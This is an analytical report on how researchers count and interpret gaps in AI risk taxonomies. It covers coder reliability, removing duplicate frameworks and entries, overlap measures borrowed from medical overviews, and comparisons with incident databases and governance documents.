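|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage acknowledge any AI risk? | Cohen's kappa | 0.64–0.88 | 0.43–0.72 |
| Which risks? | Mean Jaccard similarity | 0.51–0.76 | 0.48–0.64 |

The model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. This is good evidence that it codes the common risks about as reliably as people do, because those risks supply most of the labels. But the figures in the second row are averages over all the risks. If a risk occurs in one passage out of 200, a sample of 500 passages would contain only two or three examples, and the model could miss all of them without noticeably changing the average.

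Rare categories were a problem for Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, since fewer than 5% of the research papers they studied engage with the other field in any depth. They checked all 172 papers that GPT-6 Luna had first placed in one of the rare groups, plus 100 random papers from the large disengaged group. The initial kappa between the model and the researchers was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, the researchers read the model's reasoning and changed their own scores if they found it convincing. Kappa then rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

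The first pair of figures is the better guide to reliability, because the second measures agreement after one side had seen the other's arguments. The discussion may well have made the final labels more accurate, but the agreement that followed isn't an independent check of the model.

The checked sample is much better for finding papers wrongly marked as rare than for finding rare papers the model missed. It includes every paper the model called rare, but only 100 of the other 3,364. Even if all 100 had been correct, up to about 3% of the unchecked papers, or nearly 100, could still belong in a rare group (at 95% confidence). Adding those to the final count of 163 rare papers would raise the share from 4.6% to about 7%.

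*Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) reviews research on AI agents for social good. Two models coded each paper, and a person coded 50 of them. The review reports a separate kappa for each field, such as a system's level of autonomy. For each field it uses the model that did better, which was Llama-3.3-70B for autonomy and GPT-4o for the rest. The 50 papers were chosen to include many on which the models disagreed, so the review treats its kappas as a lower bound for the whole collection. That is plausible for percentage agreement but less certain for kappa, which can fall when an answer becomes rarer even if percentage agreement rises.

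### Finding the misses

A kappa for a field or a whole scheme combines its common and rare categories. For AI risks, sensitivity and specificity for each of the 24 subdomains would be most useful, but the validations by Saeri and colleagues and for the incident tracker report results for whole schemes instead.

A larger random sample wouldn't solve this for the rarest subjects. With three AI welfare entries among 1,506, a random sample of 100 would usually contain none, and a coder who never used the category would be right on 99.8% of the entries. The reviewer has to search for likely cases. For AI welfare, that means checking the three known entries and any others that contain words such as "sentience", "suffering" or "moral status". A random selection of the remaining entries would catch cases that use none of those words.

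Two outside coders would then classify the mixed set without seeing the original codes. Because likely cases would be heavily overrepresented, the reviewer would have to weight each group by its size in the database before estimating how many entries the original coder missed.

Language models could help choose the likely cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that future versions of the incident tracker could score the relevance of every category instead of picking one. Scoring the repository's entries in the same way would identify those for which AI welfare came a close second. The single-code rule now leaves these entries out of the AI welfare count, and a person could read them in an afternoon.

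## Removing double counting

Slattery and colleagues in one passage call the 1,725 entries in their frameworks "distinct risks", which is inaccurate because many repeat one another. Nobody has published a count of how many different risks there are.

### Where the repeats come from

| How a risk gets counted twice | Example | Measures affected |
|---|---|---|
| One framework lists it at two levels | "Privacy risks" as a category, with the leaking of sensitive information as a subcategory | Mainly entry share |
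| One group publishes several versions of a framework | Three papers by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023 | Entry share and framework share |
| A literature review repeats risks from frameworks that are also in the collection | Possible with the reviews by Hagendorff, by McLean and colleagues, and by Uuk and colleagues | Entry share and framework share |
| An author borrows a category from an earlier framework and cites it | A new taxonomy that takes its privacy category from one of the Weidinger papers | Entry share and framework share |

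A reviewer can keep only the lowest level of each framework, so that a heading isn't counted alongside its own subheadings. Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy has six areas and 20 subcategories, so counting both levels produces 26 rows for 20 risks. Three papers of that size would produce 78 rows, but if they list mostly the same risks, there may be little more than 20 different ones.

Slattery and colleagues call the risks in the three Weidinger papers "near-identical", and they used descriptions from all three when writing their coding rules. The 2023 paper covers all 13 subdomains in the 2022 paper, plus two more. Wirtz and colleagues published related governance frameworks in 2020 and 2022. The repository includes both the 2024 interim version and the 2025 final version of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

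Twenty of the repository's documents are narrative reviews or surveys, and seven are systematic reviews. Excluding them all would avoid counting their sources twice, but it would also reduce the coverage of AI welfare to zero, because both frameworks that include it are based on literature reviews.

Borrowed categories are the hardest repeats to find. Even a document that proposes its own scheme may take some categories from an older one. A 2025 taxonomy by Li and colleagues and the 2022 Weidinger paper together cover 16 subdomains, 12 of which appear in both. They overlap more than the two Wirtz papers do, although they share no authors. The coverage matrix doesn't show whether Li and colleagues borrowed these categories or developed them independently.

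### A measure from medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they write an overview, which is a review of systematic reviews. Several reviews of the same treatment often include the same clinical trials. Pieper, Antoine and colleagues (2014), in *Systematic review finds overlapping reviews were not mentioned in every other overview*, introduced a measure of this overlap, now known as the corrected covered area:

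Corrected covered area = (*N* − *r*) ÷ (*rc* − *r*)

Here *c* is the number of reviews, *r* is the number of different trials, and *N* is the number of inclusions, so a trial that appears in three reviews adds three to *N*. The numerator is the number of repeats, and the denominator is the number there would be if every review included every trial. The result is 0% if no trial appears twice and 100% if all the reviews include the same trials.

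Suppose three reviews together include 15 different trials. Three trials appear in all three reviews, three in two, and nine in only one. Then *N* is 9 + 6 + 9 = 24, and the corrected covered area is (24 − 15) ÷ (45 − 15) = 9 ÷ 30 = 30%.

Researchers usually describe a value below 5% as slight overlap, 5–10% as moderate, 10–15% as high and anything above 15% as very high. The example would therefore count as very high.

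A single figure for a whole collection can hide large overlaps between individual reviews. *Operative Versus Non-Operative Management for Pancreatic Trauma* (2026) covers six reviews, which include 95 different studies a total of 137 times. Its corrected covered area is 8.8%, which counts as moderate overlap. Yet one review contains 20 of the 24 studies in a second and 16 of the 17 in a third.

Bracchiglione, Meza and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews*, criticise the thresholds as arbitrary and untested. They built 16 versions of the table of trials for each of seven published overviews. For an overview of health assessments for older people, the overlap ranged from 5.2% (moderate) to 18.7% (very high), depending on how they built the table. One choice was whether to leave out pairings of a review with a trial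 published after it, since the review couldn't have included that trial. Another was whether to leave out reviews and trials that had no data on the outcome of interest. They recommend reporting these choices and giving the overlap for each pair of reviews as well as the overall figure.

### Adapting the measure to taxonomies

A reviewer of taxonomies first has to decide what to count in place of clinical trials. Counting the subdomains in the coverage matrix gives a misleading result, because it mostly reflects how broad the categories are. The 72 frameworks with usable risks have 607 crosses across 24 subdomains, so the corrected covered area would be (607 − 24) ÷ (24 × 72 − 24), or 34%. This is almost the same as the share of subdomains that the average framework covers, which is 35%. With the seven broad domains instead, the corrected covered area would be about two-thirds. Both values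 count as very high by medical standards.

The closer equivalent of a trial is an original description of a risk. The reviewer would trace each entry back to the document that first described the risk in that form. If three taxonomies had 24 entries that came from 15 original descriptions, the corrected covered area would again be 30%, but it would now measure borrowing.

Three further adjustments would be necessary:

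- The reviewer needs a rule for categories that an author borrowed and then changed, such as a category for leaked training data that a later author widened to include surveillance.
- Successive versions of a framework should count as one, or the figure will mix a group's reuse of its own work with borrowing by others.
- The reviewer should leave out impossible combinations. A taxonomy from 2021 can't borrow a description from 2025. If five of the 30 possible repeats in the example were impossible for this reason, the figure would be 9 ÷ 25, or 36%.

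Tracing nearly 2,000 entries this way would take a long time. Bracchiglione and colleagues needed more than a week of full-time work per overview to build their tables, even though clinical trials are much easier to identify than ideas about risk.

### Counting each family once

A reviewer can handle successive versions more quickly by merging each family of frameworks, meaning those from one group that share most of their categories. The recount below merges four families: the three Weidinger papers, the two Wirtz papers, the two versions of the International AI Safety Report, and two papers by Hendrycks and colleagues. This reduces the 72 frameworks to 67. A family counts as covering a subdomain if any of its members does.

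| Subdomain | Before merging (of 72) | After merging (of 67) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | about 45 (63%) | about 41 (61%) |
| Exposure to toxic content | 24 (33%) | 22 (33%) |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 24 (33%) | 21 (31%) |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 23 (32%) | 20 (30%) |
| Lack of transparency | 22 (31%) | 22 (33%) |
| Dangerous capabilities | 19 (26%) | 19 (28%) |
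| Unequal performance across groups | 12 (17%) | 10 (15%) |
| Loss of consensus reality | 12 (17%) | 12 (18%) |
| Multi-agent risks | 5 (7%) | 5 (7%) |
| AI welfare and rights | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) |

The two best-known gaps stay where they were, while some of the more common subdomains change places. Lack of transparency starts below toxic content, overreliance and the devaluation of human effort, and ends level with the first and above the other two. Unequal performance and the loss of consensus reality start level, but unequal performance falls behind because three of its 12 crosses come from the Weidinger papers. (The published share for unequal performance is 16%, because Slattery and colleagues used a slightly larger denominator.)

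Merging lowers a subdomain's share only if the extra documents cover it more often than the other frameworks do. Two of the five extra documents (40%) covered unequal performance, compared with 17% of all frameworks, so its share fell. No family had more than one document covering dangerous capabilities, so that share rose.

The Weidinger papers also contribute three crosses to each of the 13 subdomains that the repository's scheme took from the 2022 paper. Merging just these three papers would narrow the gap in average coverage between those subdomains and those the repository added from 14 percentage points to about 12.

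*Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews* (Lunny, Pieper and colleagues, 2021) describes overlap in medicine as a problem of precision, not bias. If an analysis includes a trial twice, its result looks more certain than it is. Bracchiglione and colleagues think overlap can also bias a result by giving the repeated trial too much influence. The recount supports their view for taxonomies, because the repeated documents cover some subjects far more often than others, so counting them more than once changes the shares.

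### Which documents belong to a family

The two Hendrycks papers, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), are the most doubtful family. They have two authors in common but aren't versions of the same framework. Together they cover nine subdomains, but only three appear in both.

| Pair of documents | Subdomains shared | Subdomains covered by either |
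|---|---|---|
| Weidinger 2022 and 2023 | 13 | 15 |
| International AI Safety Report, interim and final | 10 | 12 |
| Wirtz 2020 and 2022 | 7 | 14 |
| Hendrycks 2022 and 2023 | 3 | 9 |
| Deng 2023 and Sun 2023 | 5 | 6 |
| MLCommons benchmark, versions 0.5 and 1.0 | 4 | 8 |

If papers must share most of their categories to count as a family, the Hendrycks papers should stay separate. Unequal performance would then appear in 10 of 68 frameworks, still 15%. By the same standard, the reviewer should merge two 2023 papers on the safety of language models that the recount left separate. Deng, Sun and the same three colleagues wrote both, listed in a different order.

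The MLCommons documents describe two versions of an AI safety test that share only half of their subdomains. A reviewer would put them in the same family when grouping documents by authorship or version, but not when grouping them by content.

Under a generous rule for merging, the reviewer could also merge the two MLCommons documents, and the Deng and Sun papers with a third 2023 paper by some of the same authors. Combined with merging the original four families, this would leave 64 frameworks. Toxic content would then appear in 19 of them (30%), the same number as dangerous capabilities. Before any merging, toxic content appeared in five more frameworks than dangerous capabilities did.

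An even broader rule could merge all documents from one institution. Six of the documents come from DeepMind, but one of these, Shevlane and colleagues' paper on evaluating models for extreme risks, covers just two subdomains and has little in common with the Weidinger papers. Merging them would count colleagues with different interests as a single source.

The reviewer must also decide how to count a family whose members differ. Keeping only the latest version reflects what the group now thinks, or at least what it last chose to write about. It would lower dangerous capabilities from 28% to 27% and the loss of consensus reality from 18% to 16%, because only the earlier Hendrycks paper covers them. Lunny and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a hypothetical overview of three medical reviews. Selecting the largest review would leave out four recent trials, and selecting either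 the newest or the best-conducted one would leave out six.

### Weighting instead of merging

A reviewer can keep all the documents and give them different weights. To weight by family, the reviewer divides one vote equally among the members, so each Weidinger paper gets a third of a vote. The result is the same as merging when all members cover a subdomain, but the family contributes only part of its vote when some members don't. Loss of consensus reality would get a third of a vote from the Weidinger family and half a vote from the Hendrycks family, for a share of 16%.

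Weighting by citations gives more influence to documents that are cited more often. Slattery and colleagues published Google Scholar citation counts from November 2025 for the 20 most cited documents in the repository, which have 6,123 citations in total. The table uses only these 20 documents.

| Weighting of the 20 most cited documents | Unequal performance | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
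| None | 30% | 15% |
| By family | 24% | 18% |
| By citations | 42% | 10% |

Weighting by family narrows the difference between the two subdomains, while weighting by citations widens it. The three Weidinger papers all cover unequal performance and have 1,913 citations, or 31% of the total, so citation weighting magnifies the repetition that merging families would remove. Counting the Weidinger and Wirtz families once each, using the citations of each family's most cited paper, would reduce the 42% to 34%.

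The choice of these 20 documents also affects the results. Dangerous capabilities are more common than unequal performance across all 72 frameworks, but less common among the 20, even without weighting. The frameworks that cover AI welfare or multi-agent risks are all outside the 20, so both subjects would have a share of zero.

Older papers have also had more time to collect citations, and dividing by age only partly corrects for this. Weighting by citations per year would give unequal performance a share of 36% and dangerous capabilities 8%. People may also cite a paper for reasons unrelated to its list of risks. The second most cited document, by Nah and colleagues, covers ChatGPT's applications as well as its challenges.

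Weighting by family is better than weighting by citations for measuring gaps in what taxonomies include, because it corrects for repeated publication without giving extra weight to well-known papers. Citation weights are useful for estimating which risks a reader of the best-known papers is likely to encounter. Publishing the unweighted count as well lets readers see how much the result depends on the choice of families.

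### Merging entries with similar wording

Merging families leaves thousands of possible repeats among individual entries. The 1,725 entries form almost 1.5 million pairs, so a reviewer would need software to find the likely matches.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, used such software on model cards, the pages on which developers describe their AI models. They collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found 64,116 with a section on risks. Of these sections, 96% were exact copies of others. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the individual risks from the text, and then looked for near-duplicates with two measures:

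- **Fuzzy matching** compares the wording of two entries, and a pair had to score at least 75 to count as a duplicate.
- **Embedding similarity** compares lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of each entry. A pair had to score above 0.85.

If a pair passed both tests, Rao and colleagues kept the longer entry. They had set the thresholds using 5% of their data, but a manual check showed that the method was only partly effective. The first author then read the risks in each MIT subdomain and removed the remaining duplicates. The second author checked the removals. They kept entries that added details about a particular model or dataset.

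The final catalog has 2,863 risks, down from 37,401 mentions before the researchers removed duplicates. Much of this 92% reduction comes from cards that had copied the same text, so it doesn't show how well the similarity measures worked. A collection of academic taxonomies would contain fewer exact copies and more paraphrases.

Rao and colleagues then compared the catalog with the MIT repository. They don't mention merging the repository's entries in the same way. If they didn't, repeated risks would count several times in the repository but only once in the catalog, which could explain some of the differences they found between developers and researchers.

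Similar wording can also describe different hazards. A program might merge the invented entries "AI agents cause harm by coordinating with each other" and "AI agents cause harm by failing to coordinate with each other" because they share nearly all their words, even though the first describes collusion and the second describes its opposite. "AI spreads false information" and "People use AI to spread false information" also look alike, but the repository puts accidental misinformation and deliberate disinformation in different domains.

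The opposite error is to count one hazard twice because two authors describe it in different words. A program that relies on wording is prone to both errors. Embeddings should reduce this double counting, but a similarity threshold loose enough to catch every paraphrase will also merge more hazards that are merely related.

Comparing entries only within the same subdomain, as Rao and colleagues did in their manual check, makes the work manageable. The 120 or so entries on toxic content form about 7,100 pairs, and a program could select the few hundred most similar for a person to read. But comparing within subdomains misses duplicates that coders put in different ones.

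A merged entry must also name every framework it came from. If a reviewer merged the three or so entries on AI welfare and recorded only the source of the longest, the number of frameworks counted as covering the subject would wrongly fall from two to one.

### When a repeat is worth keeping

Coverage measures count how many taxonomies list each risk, so a reviewer should remove a repeated entry only when it adds no separate judgement about what belongs on a list of risks. If the reviewer merged every repeat and dropped the record of who had listed it, a hazard in 50 taxonomies would count the same as a hazard in one. The reviewer could then not calculate the share of frameworks that include each risk or identify gaps.

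Bracchiglione and colleagues similarly argue that overlap between medical reviews can be legitimate replication, and that agreement between reviews with different methods or inclusion rules may strengthen confidence in a finding. Likewise, if a government office, an insurance company and a university group each work out their own list of risks and all include cyberattacks, that is some evidence of a consensus that cyberattacks belong on such lists.

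Few taxonomies are developed independently of earlier ones. The 2021 Weidinger paper has 1,106 citations, so many later authors have probably read it, and their agreement may partly reflect its influence. An author who borrows a category has still decided that it is worth including, so the repeat is some evidence of consensus, though weaker than an independent discovery. Even a second version by the same group can contain a new decision. The 2022 Wirtz framework covers 14 subdomains, twice as many as the 2020 one, so the group had to choose which seven to add.

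Whether to count borrowed categories therefore depends on what the reviewer wants to know. A developer who uses a published taxonomy as a checklist will see both borrowed and original risks, so a reviewer studying what such checklists omit should count both. To find out how many groups independently consider a risk important, the reviewer should trace the citations and discount borrowed categories.

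## Deciding whether a low count is too low

AI welfare appears in 3% of frameworks, but the coverage matrix can't show what the share should be. To call the subject underrepresented, a reviewer has to compare the 3% with a benchmark, and there are three main candidates.

| Standard of comparison | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Every general framework should include every category | Every category belongs on every list, whatever the list is for |
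| Every framework whose scope includes a hazard should list it | The reviewer can tell what each author set out to cover |
| The counts should match another body of evidence, such as incident reports, laws or experts' ratings of severity | The other evidence is a good guide to what matters, and risks that matter more should take up more of the list |

### Every category in every framework

If every framework should cover every subdomain, all 24 subdomains have gaps. Even unfair discrimination, the most widely covered, is missing from 37% of frameworks. For the 72 frameworks with usable risks, the matrix has 1,121 empty cells, only 70 of which are under AI welfare.

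A reviewer could instead compare each subdomain with the average share, which is 35%. Thirteen of the 24 subdomains are below it now. This comparison makes the rarest subjects stand out, but some subdomains would still be below average if every framework covered twice as much.

The strict standard makes most sense for checklists, because a developer loses little time by reading about a risk that turns out not to apply. Slattery and colleagues use a similar standard when they suggest that people writing new frameworks consider including more of the repository's risks. They don't expect every document to meet it, though, and they point readers with a narrow interest, such as medical diagnosis, to specialised taxonomies.

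### Leaving out frameworks with a different scope

The documents in the repository are about different kinds of AI. Slattery and colleagues found that 27 of the 74 never define the kind they mean, while 13 are about large language models, 10 about generative AI, 8 about general-purpose AI and 4 about artificial general intelligence. There is good reason to include hate speech in a taxonomy of what chatbots write, but very little reason to include it in a taxonomy of faults in industrial AI systems.

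The table below shows three shares from the coverage matrix, recalculated for different sets of frameworks. It uses titles as a rough guide to scope. Of the 72 titles, 22 mention language models, generative AI or chatbots.

| Frameworks counted | Number | Toxic content | Multi-agent risks | AI welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with usable risks | 72 | 24 (33%) | 5 (7%) | 2 (3%) |
| Title names language models, generative AI or chatbots | 22 | 16 (73%) | 1 (5%) | 0 |
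| All others | 50 | 8 (16%) | 4 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Includes the risk of AI pursuing its own goals | 35 | 8 (23%) | 4 (11%) | 2 (6%) |

Toxic content appears in 33% of all the frameworks, but in nearly three-quarters of those about systems that produce text and images. It looks moderately neglected overall mainly because many of the frameworks are about other systems.

AI welfare and multi-agent risks are rare in every row. Whether an AI system can suffer is mostly a question about advanced AI, so the last row includes only frameworks that discuss AI pursuing its own goals, a sign that the author had such systems in mind. Only 6% of those frameworks mention AI welfare. Coverage would reach the 35% average only if no more than five of the 72 frameworks had any reason to mention AI welfare, which is hard to believe.

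The corresponding limit for multi-agent risks is fourteen frameworks. This limit is more plausible, since a reviewer could argue that these risks belong only in frameworks about AI systems that act autonomously.

Titles are a crude guide to scope. Anwar and colleagues' research agenda has "large language models" in its title, but a reviewer who excluded it for that reason would lose one of the five frameworks that cover multi-agent risks. A better rule would use the aims that each author states in the introduction. The reviewer would write this rule before seeing the counts, because otherwise it is easy to keep narrowing the scope until a gap disappears.

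Decisions about scope can also hide a disagreement. An author who is sure that no AI system will ever be sentient will consider AI welfare outside the scope of a risk taxonomy. A reviewer who accepts this scope and excludes the taxonomy when calculating the share that cover AI welfare also accepts the author's view of sentience.

### Two low figures in one article

Slattery and colleagues found that 13% of the risks in their review occur before deployment, but they won't call that share too low because the review has no evidence about frequency or severity. They are firmer about AI welfare, writing that its limited coverage, in "only two documents", deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out sentience in increasingly advanced systems.

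The review has no such evidence about harm to AI systems either, but that judgement needs less evidence. A reviewer who says that 13% is too low needs at least a rough idea of the correct share, whereas one who says that a subject should be on more than two of 74 lists only needs to think that the possibility is worth including in a general list. The reason Slattery and colleagues give for including it is that nobody can yet rule out sentience in AI systems. A reader who finds sentient AI too unlikely to include can reject that reason without disputing the count.

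They drop their caution about development-stage risks later in the article. In their advice to researchers, they describe it as a finding that risks caused by people before deployment "receive minimal attention". These risks make up 5% to 7% of entries, but they don't state what share would be enough.

Whether pre-deployment risks seem under-covered also depends on the measure. They make up 13% of entries, but 46 of the 74 documents (62%) include at least one. Unfair discrimination appears in about the same share of documents. So most taxonomies mention pre-deployment risks but give them fewer entries.

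An equal split between risks before and after deployment would be a strange target. A hiring program may pick up its bias during training, but applicants miss out on jobs because of it only after the program is in use. An author listing harms will usually describe the missed jobs. Only 16% of the entries on unfair discrimination place it before deployment.

### Developers, researchers and reported incidents

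Rao and colleagues used the repository's seven domains to compare researchers' lists of risks with developers' model cards and records of past harms. For researchers, they took 967 entries from an early version of the repository. For developers, they used all 37,401 mentions of risk in the model cards they had collected, rather than the shorter, deduplicated catalog, because the other two sources also contain repeats. For past harms, they used the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025, which summarise 4,406 media reports. A language model sorted each incident three times, and they kept a category if it came up at least twice.

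| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety and discrimination & toxicity, combined | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious actors & misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy & security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic & environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Misinformation has the lowest framework share of any domain in the repository. Its count also looks low when compared with incidents, because its share of incidents is twice its share of researchers' entries.

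Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of incidents but only 5% of the repository's current entries. A reviewer comparing subdomains with one another would have missed this gap, because 37% of frameworks cover these risks, slightly above the average for a subdomain.

Discrimination and toxicity make up 27% of incidents but 14% of the repository's current entries. By this standard the domain is underrepresented, even though it contains the most widely covered subdomain. Rao and colleagues also advise researchers to pay more attention to discrimination. AI pursuing its own goals is overrepresented by the same standard, with 7% of current entries and less than 1% of incidents.

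Rao and colleagues call a risk a blind spot when researchers mention it less often than it occurs among incidents. When researchers mention a risk more often than it occurs, as with socioeconomic harm, the paper calls them forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, some blind spots may be exaggerated. The shares have to add up to 100%, so when slow harms are missing from the incidents, every other kind of harm gets too large a share and can look more neglected than it is.

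Suppose a complete record of harm contained socioeconomic harms and problems of human-computer interaction in the same proportions as the researchers' lists, 25% in total instead of 6%. All the other incident shares would shrink by a fifth. Malicious use would fall from 22% to about 18%, almost the same as the researchers' 17%, eliminating that blind spot. Misinformation would fall from 13% to about 10%, still well above the researchers' 6%.

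Another difficulty is that one taxonomy entry can cover many incidents. A thousand scams with faked videos could be a thousand incidents, but a taxonomy needs only one entry for them, so it would make little sense to add entries on fraud until their share matched fraud's share of incidents. The stronger evidence of a gap is that 63% of frameworks have no entry on fraud, although it is among the most frequently reported harms.

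The developers' figures depend heavily on what model cards are for. Of the 64,116 cards with a section on risks, 52,983 still had the template's default text there, and all the mentions came from 9,668 others. Most models on Hugging Face are language models. Rao and colleagues identified the risk sections by searching for words that included "bias", "limitations" and "safety", which favours the two domains that developers mention most. A person who uploads a model knows how it performs in tests but has no particular knowledge of its effect on wages, so the fact that model cards almost never mention socioeconomic harm doesn't show that developers think it unimportant.

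### What incident reports leave out

In Rao and colleagues' count, the three largest domains were discrimination and toxicity (27%), system safety (24%) and malicious use (22%). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker uses the same database and the same seven domains. If malicious use is also common in the tracker, this mainly confirms that two groups classified the reports similarly and adds little evidence about how common malicious use is.

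The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that people submit incident reports voluntarily, so some kinds of incident are more likely to be reported than others, and that the reports vary in detail. Its harm-severity scale rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as the initiative's example of jobs lost to automation.

In one invented case, a caller uses a cloned voice to steal 20,000 dollars from a retired teacher. The theft has a known victim and date, and a local newspaper reports it. In a second invented case, a publisher that used to hire forty translators a year hires thirty, then fifteen, then none. The decline is too gradual to be news on any one day, and nobody can say which translators would have been hired. The second case may cost people far more money, but it is much less likely to be recorded as an incident.

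Incident reports are an even worse standard for AI welfare. Nobody can establish that an AI system has suffered, so an incident database would contain almost no cases whether or not such suffering occurs. Incident reports also can't show whether the count for development-stage risks is too low. The public mostly learns about a failure once a product is in use, so a comparison with incidents would probably make 13% look too high.

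Rare catastrophes pose a similar problem. A risk taxonomy should include some events that have never happened, and the incident count for such an event stays at zero until it happens, which is too late for the count to be useful.

### Laws and other governance documents

The governance mapping by the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET instead uses AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations and standards about AI. CSET reported on a pilot with more than 950 documents and announced an update with over 1,000 in April 2026. The table below shows some of the subdomains that these documents cover most and least. It leaves out governance failure, which the language model misapplied.

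| Subdomain | Framework share in the repository (rank of 24) | Position among governance documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 34% (joint 12th) | Top five |
| Lack of transparency | 30% (17th) | Top five |
| Power centralization | 41% (8th) | Bottom five |
| Environmental harm | 38% (9th) | Bottom five |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 32% (16th) | Bottom five |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% (23rd) | Bottom five |
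| AI welfare | 3% (24th) | Bottom five |

The two best-known gaps are also among the five least-covered subdomains in governance documents, along with power centralization, environmental harm and the devaluation of human effort. The next-lowest subdomains in the repository, the loss of consensus reality and unequal performance, each appear in 16% of frameworks but are outside the bottom five in governance documents. From the same counts, a reviewer could conclude that researchers write too much about the concentration of power or that lawmakers do too little about it, depending on whether the reviewer used the laws or the researchers' lists as the standard.

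Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, also found that governance instruments leave economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. He scored 21 instruments on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement, and the average was 0.64. The average is low partly because it treats every instrument as if it should deal with every risk. If each instrument had enforceable rules on six risks and didn't mention the other 23, the average would be about 0.62, even though each might be working as intended.

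Selection can explain part of the agreement between these two studies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The MIT AI Governance Map* describes AGORA's scope as documents that directly and substantively address AI. A government could use ordinary competition law to prevent one company from dominating the AI market, and environmental permits to limit data centres' water consumption. Those rules wouldn't be in AGORA unless they dealt with AI specifically. The archive therefore tends to omit government action on the risks that appear least covered.

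The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that most of the documents are in English and from the United States, that the majority are federal, and that many are proposals. Proposals count as much as laws in force, even if they never pass. Comparing the pilot with the update is also risky because the team switched from a five-point scale to a three-point one between the two, according to a summary of the CSET update.

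The initiative has interpreted the low counts in different ways. On one version of its website, it took them as a sign that legislators would rather devote resources to model safety than to "human centered risks such as AI Welfare and Rights". This inferred what legislators want from a count of documents. It also misdescribed the category, which is about harm to AI systems, not humans. On the same page, the initiative cautioned that the subject might be getting little attention everywhere. It is more careful when discussing the subdomain results, where it suggests that some topics may be covered more because policy debate on them is more mature, because technical or legal tools are available, or because they fit more easily into existing regulatory concepts.

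### From a table to a headline

A finding from August 2024 shows how a count can become a claim of neglect. In the first version of the repository, the broadest framework, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* by Gabriel and colleagues, covered 16 of the 23 subdomains. MIT CSAIL announced the result in a press release, and FM, a magazine for finance professionals, reported it in an article titled *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*.

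| Where | How the finding appears | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage data | 16 of 23 subdomains | Nothing yet |
| Body of the MIT CSAIL release | The broadest framework covered "only 70%" | "Only" implies that it should have covered more |
| Start of the release | The most thorough framework "overlooks" about 30% of the risks | Subdomains have become risks, and absence has become oversight |
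| Opening summary of the release | Significant gaps "in our understanding" | Lists of risks have become human knowledge |
| Headline in FM magazine | "Critical" knowledge gaps in AI governance | Knowledge about risks has become knowledge about governance |

The word "overlooks" turned the count into a claim of neglect. Gabriel and colleagues were writing about AI assistants, and the coverage data don't show whether they failed to think of the other seven subdomains or left them out on purpose. Changing "subdomains" to "risks" also introduced a factual error, because a framework that covers 70% of the subdomains can contain far less than 70% of the 777 entries, for example if it has only one entry in each subdomain it covers.

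The repository leaves out specialist papers on single categories, so gaps in its taxonomies are weak evidence of gaps in knowledge. They are even weaker evidence about governance, which the repository didn't measure in 2024.

The release also stated that misinformation and human-computer interaction "received comparatively less attention", as they were covered in 44% and 41% of documents. This is accurate as a comparison between domains, but a reader could easily take it to mean that 41% is too low, and the release gave no standard for judging that.

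Journalists don't always make a finding sound stronger than it is. MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* reported that 65% of the risks in the repository's first version occurred after deployment and 10% before. It presented both figures as insights about the literature and didn't call the 10% too low. However, it also suggested that academics could use the repository to find gaps in current knowledge, which treats gaps in the lists as gaps in what is known.

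Several of the 2024 figures had changed by December 2025. Competitive dynamics, which the release listed among the rarest subdomains, rose from 12% to 21%. Human-computer interaction, previously the least covered domain, rose from 41% to 52%, and misinformation became the least covered.

A hurried reader might also credit the repository with a claim of omission that appears near a citation of it but doesn't come from its counts. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. They cite the repository as an example of a taxonomy that deals with causes and accountability. Soon afterwards they write that existing taxonomies often overlook the details of particular deployments and communities, and probably overrepresent the views of AI developers.

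The repository doesn't show that AI risk taxonomies lack details of particular deployments, and it couldn't easily do so. Its reviewers excluded frameworks about a single sector or place, so it would lack those details even if specialised taxonomies were full of them. It also has no direct measure of developers' influence. The nearest figure is that 15 of its 74 documents have a corresponding author from industry, compared with 40 from universities. This gives little support to the claim that developers influence the taxonomies, but doesn't refute it, since academics may share the developers' outlook. François and colleagues rely mainly on examples, such as faulty translations in asylum cases and invented passages in medical transcripts.

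Their report also shows that a subject can be absent from a list without being neglected. Its table of risks in scope has five categories: child safety, content safety, bias, privacy and model integrity. The participants called the effects of AI on work, education and the environment vital research priorities, but left them out because the group was focusing on tools that developers can use now. A reviewer who coded only the table would record environmental harm as missing.

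### What a claim about a gap should state

A reader can judge a claim that a risk is underrepresented if it includes seven details:

- **Corpus and date:** which documents the reviewer counted, how they were chosen, and the version of the database.
- **Unit:** whether the figure is a share of frameworks or of entries, and whether a passing mention counts.
- **Denominator:** the number of documents or entries, with any exclusions for scope or missing data.
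- **Scheme and its age:** which set of categories the reviewer used, when the category was added, and whether anyone rechecked the older documents for it.
- **Coding check:** how many people coded the entries and how often they agreed on this category in particular.
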